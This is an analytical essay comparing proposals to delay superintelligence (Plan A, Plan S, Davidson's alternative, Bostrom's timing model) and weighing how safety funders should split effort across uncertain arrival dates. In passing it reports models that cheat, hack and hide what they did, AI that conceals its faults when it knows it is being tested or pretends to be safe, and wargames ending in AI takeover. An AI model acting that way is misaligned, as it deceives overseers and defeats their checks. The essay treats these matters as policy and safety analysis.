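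The usual objection to a US pause is that China would catch up. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to do so. Kokotajlo is less worried, because Chinese companies copy so many ideas from American companies that slowing the US would slow China too. The two views are compatible, since copying could bring Chinese companies level with American ones but not ahead of them. A US pause of a few months would therefore erase much of the American lead without necessarily putting China ahead, while a pause of several years would depend on China choosing not to go on alone.

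### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal for a longer delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario whose main path is Plan A. The group published it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China delay it until 2040. The group assumes the US makes wise decisions and every other country behaves as it realistically would.

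The agreement begins in 2029, when each government declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect them. Most of the chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and only a few factories can make more chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' sales records.

Companies then stop training new models for about six months while the two sides set up equipment to monitor the data centres. They can still run existing models for customers. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready, so work on it would have to start before the agreement. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

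When training resumes, companies must publish nearly everything about it, including their methods, their models' designs and the logs of their training data centres. Customers' conversations and model weights stay private. The group calls this "total research transparency". If one government dislikes what it sees in the other country, it can object and bargain. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

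The governments also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. They try to ensure that most of the improvement comes from more computing power rather than better algorithms, because nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that is about as good as the best human experts. The governments limit how many copies companies may make, and vast numbers of these copies work on alignment in guarded data centres. The second halt ends in 2040 only because the scenario assumes that this research succeeds.

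The agreement also needs protection against collapse, because the world would by then have far more computing power than in 2029. China would therefore build its new data centres in a country such as Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the US would build its new ones in a country such as Mongolia. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy its rival's new chips without attacking the rival's home territory. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

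Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The government supports everyone else with a dividend.

The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He thinks it would most likely fail because regulators approved an AI they wrongly believed was safe, probably in the early years, when they had the least experience. He now regrets that the scenario has the US negotiate with China before regulating its own companies. Regulating first would bring some benefit at once and show China that the US was serious.

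### Stopping for longer

The main alternative to Plan A is Plan S, under which countries stop making AI more capable and do not plan to start again soon. MIRI researchers drafted a full agreement of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would hold back superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades.

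The limits apply to the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The coalition would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already well known in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They still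 prefer it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

Toby Ord also wants a ban without an end date. He told Wiblin that he prefers the word *moratorium* to *pause*, because people expect development to resume automatically after a pause. Under a moratorium, anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to persuade society that there was a compelling reason to lift the ban. Ord thinks humanity hasn't established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it.

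When a six-month pause ends, regulators who are still unsure have to justify extending it, and companies have spent those months preparing to start again. A moratorium stays in place while regulators are unsure. Ord accepts that a ban could provoke a backlash, but a long one might also become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors stopped betting that it would end. His example is human cloning and genetic enhancement. Intellectuals around 1900 would have expected every country to breed superior people as soon as science allowed it, but almost none do, mainly because people came to think it was wrong.

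### Which assumptions favour which plan

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, said in a forum discussion of the scenario that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The choice between the two plans depends mainly on three questions.

| Question | Favours Plan A | Favours a longer stop |
|---|---|---|
| How long would the agreement last? | A decade or so | Several decades |
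| How dangerous are covert projects? | Dangerous enough that the open projects must stay ahead | Weak enough for inspectors and spies to contain |
| Does stronger AI help safety research? | Yes, and people can control it well enough to use it | Not much, or it is too dangerous to build |

Past treaties offer some guidance on how long an agreement to delay superintelligence might last. The US and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals for about three decades under the START agreements, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an agreement on AI is likely to fail after ten years, people need to have solved alignment by then, which is why Plan A lets AI development continue. If it could last fifty years, there would be much less reason to accept the dangers of building expert-level AI in the 2030s.

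In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, an explosion that the open projects could complete in a year with nearly all of the world's chips would take a covert project with the missing 1.5% about 19 years. This fits the AI Futures Project's own conclusion that a covert project would need more than a decade.

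A better algorithm could overturn that calculation. One commenter in the forum discussion expected researchers to find a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Under Plan A they would publish it, and anybody with a few hidden chips could use it. The commenter wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would stop the American and Chinese governments, which would both know the secret, from using it without telling each other. Nobody had a good answer, so a very efficient algorithm would endanger both plans, although Plan S at least tries to stop people from looking for one.

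Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade without AI's help. He thinks it might take a few years with a huge number of trustworthy expert-level AIs. Anyone who thinks nobody could make such AIs trustworthy has little reason to build them. Some supporters of a longer stop would instead use the time to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo thinks raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 30 years, longer than he expects any agreement to last.

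### How a slowdown could make the next race faster

Davidson's main criticism of Plan A is that it lets countries build up computing power that would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold between the start of the agreement and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the same rule as before, an intelligence explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and 25 × 25 = 625 times faster if it did so in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. The rule may not hold over such a wide range, but even a tenth of that acceleration would leave governments almost no time to react.

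Banned algorithms would add to the danger because anyone who broke the agreement could use them immediately. More companies and countries would also have the means to try. Each would know that a rival could win within days, which would give it a reason to move first.

Plan A relies on the threat to destroy chips to prevent this. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and respond within a few days, but he worries most that they would choose not to respond. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would here protect the country that cheats. If the US broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres, but the US would then destroy China's. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the US. In the scenario, it has a little over half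 as much computing power as the US in 2040, but it would fall back to about a tenth, because each country keeps its older chips.

He would do the reverse of Plan A, at least at first, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, nobody could race at full speed until they had built more chips, which takes years. He also thinks this keeps options open, because countries could easily decide to build data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy any.

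Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with such a plan but preferred his own for several reasons. Discovering an algorithm is irreversible, unlike building a data centre, which people can destroy. New kinds of AI are more likely than larger numbers of a familiar kind to break existing safety methods. Safe methods may also need far more computing power. If an AI that reasons in readable text costs ten times as much to run as one that does not, people could still require readable reasoning if chips were plentiful.

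Davidson is right that threats to destroy most of the economy are hard to believe, and this is the weakest part of Plan A. His argument about keeping options open is less convincing, because software progress is at least as hard to reverse as a building boom and can leak to covert projects. A plan that slowed both software progress and construction would avoid much of each danger, but it would also give up some of the growth and safety research that extra computing power would allow. How much this matters also depends on the risk without an agreement. As Davidson points out, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse if the chance of extinction is already 99%, but it could do a lot of harm if the chance is 10% and a chip shortage would otherwise have kept progress slow.

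### Rivals, inspectors and politics

Amodei rejects a full stop mainly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Plan A would make that outcome more likely in one respect. China would nearly catch up with the US in computing power and could read all the American research, so it would be much stronger if the agreement collapsed. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. That premise is disputed, and much of Forethought's comparison of dates also depends on it. Davidson still judges that Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of a Chinese victory.

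China's weaker position today also makes an agreement possible, because a government that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept a draw. Kokotajlo thinks the US may be harder to persuade, because its leaders will believe they are winning. Chip smuggling is another obstacle. If China does not know where all its smuggled chips have gone, it cannot prove that it has no secret project, even if it wants to. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or abolish them.

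Even with honest declarations, the two governments would have to agree on what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes, although each country would be able to cripple the other's economy. Kokotajlo expects a lot of shouting at first and hopes that more formal procedures will develop. Relying on improvisation is risky when the last resort is so destructive. Arms-control treaties usually set up a commission to handle complaints, and negotiators could design one for AI now.

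In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that either the American or the Chinese government could do what Plan A requires. An American president would need Congress, the courts and data centre owners to cooperate, while the Chinese state is good at building things but poorly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure. This is a serious objection to total research transparency, which Kokotajlo himself considers probably the least likely part of the plan. It is a weaker objection to counting chips and inspecting large buildings.

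A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* raises a different objection, that millions of expert-level AIs could not work for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. Plan A's answer would be that the AIs would do only the research that regulators allowed. The whole delay therefore depends on people controlling a workforce larger and faster than they are.

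### What people lose by waiting

Delay would also mean more deaths if superintelligence could cure fatal diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Nick Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

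(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

This reasoning would make almost any risk acceptable, but people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe outweighs the loss from people dying in the meantime. The table applies Bostrom's basic assumptions to a starting risk of 50%, with a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before launch.

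| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 90% | About 20 months | 1% |

Bostrom finds that, across a wide range of assumptions, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and there is no need to wait long if it progresses very fast.

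Bostrom then considers when the delay should happen. Safety researchers may learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, with a burst of progress in the first weeks or months and fairly fast progress for another year or so. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it would even be best to speed up the development of AGI.

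The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion does depend on a narrow moral standard, since he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and anyone who gives those generations much weight should accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom told readers of the forum copy that he was not claiming his standard was correct and would not endorse it all things considered.

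One can also accept Bostrom's standard and reply that fewer people would die during a delay if medicine improved greatly in the meantime. Under Plan A, people would have expert-level AI throughout the 2030s, and in a scenario from Astral Codex Ten, it cures cancer by 2035. Bostrom agrees that falling death rates favour a longer delay, although the effect is modest in his model if people also care less about the distant future. He also doubts that new treatments would reach most patients quickly, because of clinical trials. His argument is therefore much stronger against a complete stop lasting decades than against a ten-year delay with capable AI in use.

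Both Bostrom's pause and Plan A's second halt come after AI has become very capable. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI could automate AI research, because they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when a failure would be impossible to recover from. Rushing to build very capable AI before pausing is a good idea only if people can reliably stop at that point, and companies that are racing one another may not. Until governments can enforce a late pause, deliberately speeding up the development that precedes it would be reckless.

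### What the time has to be used for

Delay reduces risk only if safety improves faster than the dangers accumulate. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, hack and sometimes hide what they have done, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

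Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, even with such models. An AI that knows people are testing it can hide its faults, so developers cannot simply release it, see what goes wrong and fix it. He expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start again with a different design.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play the governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the US and China began by agreeing to attempt something like Plan A. Those went much better on average, but about two went wrong in a similar way. The governments cut the computing power for AI development without looking at how companies used the rest. Few people could work with advanced models, and the models could not help with alignment, so several years passed with little progress. A new American administration then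 removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These exercises are weak evidence because they reflect the beliefs of the people who design and play them, but they show how a delay could fail even if everyone obeyed the rules.

Safety researchers therefore need access to strong models, and enough computing power to study them, while everyone else is slowing down. They also need to see how companies train those models, which is hard at present, according to a METR staff member writing for Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show the companies in advance that each question was clearly linked to misalignment, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss the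 companies' answers.

Governments would need to use the time as well. They can start hiring people who understand AI, tracking chips and paying for monitoring equipment before any agreement exists. Their most important task may be deciding what evidence would justify going further. If Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, ten extra years will help only if regulators become much better at telling a safe AI from one that is pretending to be safe.

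## How should effort be divided while the date is unknown?

Nobody can predict whether governments will slow AI down, which makes the date of transformative AI even harder to forecast. A large funder or a whole research field should prepare for several dates at once, while most individuals should focus on the date for which their work would do the most good. The evidence from November 2026 is a reason to put more effort into preparing for early arrival, but not to abandon work that takes longer to pay off.

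### The case for broad timelines

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, partly because well-informed experts still disagree and most of them are very unsure themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks combining the three would be a reasonable approach. In March 2026, he gave his own 80% interval for transformative AI as 3 to 100 years away.

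Ord warns against two responses to uncertainty about the date. One is to treat disagreement among experts as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which probably won't happen until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be possible.

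Ord extended the volcano analogy in his July interview. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it has no time to build earthworks to divert the lava. If the eruption might be ten years away, the town should start on the earthworks too. For AI, this means *hedging* against early arrival, or preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least ready. It also means starting slow projects that will be useful if there is time. Ord thinks the world at large does too little hedging.

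One commenter on the essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and barely changed those numbers after considering other experts' views. The commenter also argued that work aimed at early arrival is usually useful later too, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This last point is a good argument about technical tools, but a better monitoring system in 2027 will not by itself produce a treaty or a new research field by 2035.

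### Does a wide forecast still fit?

A reader commented on an AI Futures Project post in November that Kokotajlo had recently lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would beat top experts by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65%.

Others also became more worried, to varying degrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. The same post reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also discusses the many people who remain sceptical.

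The experts still disagree, but Ord's argument from disagreement works best when they are about equally well placed to judge. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, and METR has seen evidence that most forecasters haven't seen. Forecasts of late arrival therefore deserve less weight than they did in March, though still some, because METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers. A forecast that puts half its probability on the next few years can still be wide, and a forecast like that now fits the evidence better than Ord's own curve.

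### A worked division of effort

Suppose a group of funders can pay for three kinds of work: monitoring tools that an AI company could adopt within months; research on how to verify a treaty on AI chips, which takes about four years; and building a safety research community in China, which takes about ten. In the table, 2027 stands for any arrival before 2030, 2035 for arrival in the 2030s, and 2045 for anything later. Each cell shows the good the work would do if finished in time, multiplied by the chance of finishing it in time. All the numbers are illustrative.

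| Work | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 5 × 80% = 4 | 2 × 100% = 2 | 1 × 100% = 1 |
| Treaty verification | 5 × 10% = 0.5 | 5 × 80% = 4 | 3 × 100% = 3 |
| Research community in China | 5 × 0% = 0 | 6 × 50% = 3 | 6 × 100% = 6 |

Each result is the leverage of that work at that date. A forecast like Ord's might give the three dates chances of 15%, 40% and 45%. Monitoring tools then have an expected value of 0.15 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.85. A forecast like the AI Futures Project's might give 70%, 20% and 10%.

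| Work | Value, forecast like Ord's | Best share of budget | Value, forecast like the AI Futures Project's | Best share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 1.85 | 21% | 3.30 | 55% |
| Treaty verification | 3.03 | 34% | 1.45 | 24% |
| Research community in China | 3.90 | 44% | 1.20 | 20% |

The order reverses completely between the two forecasts. A person who could do any of these jobs equally well should help build the research community under the first forecast and work on monitoring under the second. Monitoring becomes the best choice when the chance of arrival before 2030 rises from 15% to about 44%, if the later dates keep their relative odds. Someone who gives the two forecasts equal weight is very close to that point, and values monitoring at 2.58 and the research community at 2.55. Being slightly better at one job should then decide which one to choose.

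The funders' choice changes much less. The budget shares assume that each doubling of effort on one kind of work adds the same benefit, so the best share for each kind is proportional to its value. About two thirds of the money (21% + 24% + 20%) goes to the same work under either forecast. If the funders follow one forecast and the other is right, the loss is equivalent to cutting their budget by about a quarter. If they average the two allocations and spend 38%, 29% and 32%, the loss is equivalent to a cut of less than 7%, whichever forecast is right.

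This calculation cannot show that all three kinds of work deserve money, because its assumption about doublings guarantees that each gets some. The finding that a compromise loses little is more general, because it follows from diminishing returns. It would not hold if projects needed some minimum effort to achieve anything, because a compromise might then leave every project below that minimum.

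Funders should not give up slow work until the forecast becomes very narrow. If we again assume that the later dates keep their relative odds from the first forecast, the research community still gets at least a tenth of the budget until the chance of arrival before 2030 reaches about 89%. On these numbers, moving from the first forecast to the second changes the best job for many people and shifts about a third of the money.

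### Who should hedge

A funder can put a fifth of its money into slow work, but a person can't usefully split a career that way. Siméon Campos made this point in 2022 while defending his comparison of strategies before and after 2030. His own timelines were fairly short, yet he wanted funders to hedge by paying for safety research in China, among other things. He thought that planning for the whole range of possible dates was too demanding for an individual, or even an organisation, and that they should instead choose a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then.

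Campos was replying to a commenter who thought it was indefensible to have "a timeline" instead of a distribution. The commenter feared that people who were too sure of an early date would take reckless gambles, and that the gains if AI came soon would not make up for the harm if it didn't. Campos thought people in AI governance were already too cautious. The commenter's warning matters most when one person's gamble can hurt everyone else, for instance by destroying a government's trust in the whole field, and much less when someone is choosing a research topic with 2028 in mind.

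Ord and Delaney also think individuals can specialise, but they would base the date each person plans for on that person's position. Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Ord says people who can achieve something now should keep at it, while those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade should not give it up because AI might come first. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and let everyone else plan for it too.

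A person's position is probably a better guide than their forecast, because people read the same forecasts but their positions differ much more. If everyone had planned around the median date, many would have switched to planning for 2027 in the same week of November, crowding the urgent work and leaving the slow work without staff. But dividing effort by position doesn't automatically produce the right proportions. A field made up mostly of students would lean too far towards preparing for late arrival, so funders would have to correct the balance.

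Under Mowshowitz's stricter test, a plan is bad if it assumes more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback for a longer wait. If every project had to pass both parts, nobody could start a doctorate. The test makes more sense for a government or a whole research field, which can have one group prepare for next year and another for 2040.

### How effort is spread now

Very little is known about how people working on AI safety divide their effort between early and late arrival dates. Ord sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but admits that the full picture is hard to know. A commenter on his essay thought the field was still doing too little to prepare for early arrival, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if time were short. They could both be right if technical researchers are mostly preparing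 for the next few years while people working on other problems assume they have decades.

Nobody appears to have published the analysis that Delaney called for. Funders report their spending by subject, which gives little information about when the work will help. A training programme, for example, might help in 2028 or in 2040. A large funder could make a rough estimate by asking each grantee when the work should start to matter, and how much of its value would remain if AI arrived two years earlier than expected.

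### Naming a year in public

A forecaster who names a year gets attention, but readers tend to remember the year and forget the uncertainty. *AI 2027* is the clearest case. In the August 2026 AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the scenario got far more attention than expected, at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had predicted. The title helped make readers focus on the date more than the team had anticipated, and some were annoyed that 2027 was not the team's median.

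The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024, and changing the scenario when his median moved later would have taken a lot of work. A co-author explained this at the time in *Introducing AI 2027* and advised readers to treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many people who heard the title never saw that advice.

The confusion continued when the group revised its forecasts. Its website first showed results based on Lifland's estimates, and journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labeled as Lifland's. The group then made Kokotajlo's estimates the default. In January 2026 it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. The changes had been gradual, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

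Lifland still thinks the scenario did good overall. Many readers came to take early arrival more seriously, and people who entered AI safety because of it probably have a clearer picture of the danger. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios followed.

Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about whether 2027 was a wise year in which to set the story. One would have set it between 2028 and 2030, so that it stayed relevant for longer and critics had less chance to call the authors wrong. Another replied that leading forecasters should warn people about serious risks that could come sooner than expected, even if the chance is below 50%. After November, the title may yet prove accurate. If 2027 passes quietly, though, the group's reputation will suffer more because it has now pointed to that year twice.

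Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This works well because it separates a possible date from a likely one, so reaching 2030 without arrival would not discredit it. A reader proposed giving the three dates by which the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, but the person who had asked for advice expected that to confuse most friends even more.

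News reports can convey uncertainty when forecasters state it clearly. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the November forecast, says in its headline that a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year. It also explains that the forecast assumes no major slowdown, and stresses that METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess.

### What should change a plan

Expert opinion has swung too often for people to change plans with every swing. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were transforming programming. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion shifted back before it came out. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for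 an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The worked example shows roughly how strong new evidence must be. Someone who starts with a 15% chance of arrival before 2030 should switch to monitoring once that chance reaches about 44%. That moves the odds from 15:85 to 44:56, which takes evidence about 4.4 times as likely if AI is coming early as if it is coming late. Someone who starts from the other forecast needs evidence about four times as likely if AI is coming late as if it is coming early.

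METR's assessment of Anthropic might meet that standard. To meet it, such a report must have had less than about a 23% chance of appearing if arrival is late, even if early arrival made it certain. Whether the chance was that low depends on how plausible one finds nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic's models sped up once because a training method reached the company late.

It helps to write down predictions in advance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff they had set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the average hid a large miss. One critic pointed out that their own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what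 they had predicted. By November, after METR's report, they thought the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario. Planners should therefore follow the measure their plan depends on, even if it is harder to track than the average.

To track the feedback loop in AI research, Todd recommends watching Anthropic's capabilities index most closely, along with METR's time horizon (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Both are becoming less informative, but staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

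Some events would be more informative than another rise in a benchmark score.

| Observation | Suggests | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes major contributions on its own to the core of model training | Earlier arrival | In October, METR found only early signs of this |
| Other developers speed up as much as Anthropic, and keep it up | Earlier arrival | A one-off catch-up by Anthropic would not explain it |
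| AI becomes good at choosing research questions and inventing new concepts | Earlier arrival | Ord doubts that AI can yet do this |
| Nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Later arrival | The extrapolations behind the November forecast would have failed |
| Governments enforce limits on AI research or training | Later arrival | Slow projects would have more time to finish |

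Evidence of early arrival can come suddenly, as METR's report did, and people may then have only months to respond. Anyone who could switch to urgent work should therefore decide beforehand which observation would make them switch and what they would work on. Evidence of late arrival builds up slowly, mostly as years pass without the expected breakthrough, so people planning slow projects shouldn't wait for it before starting.
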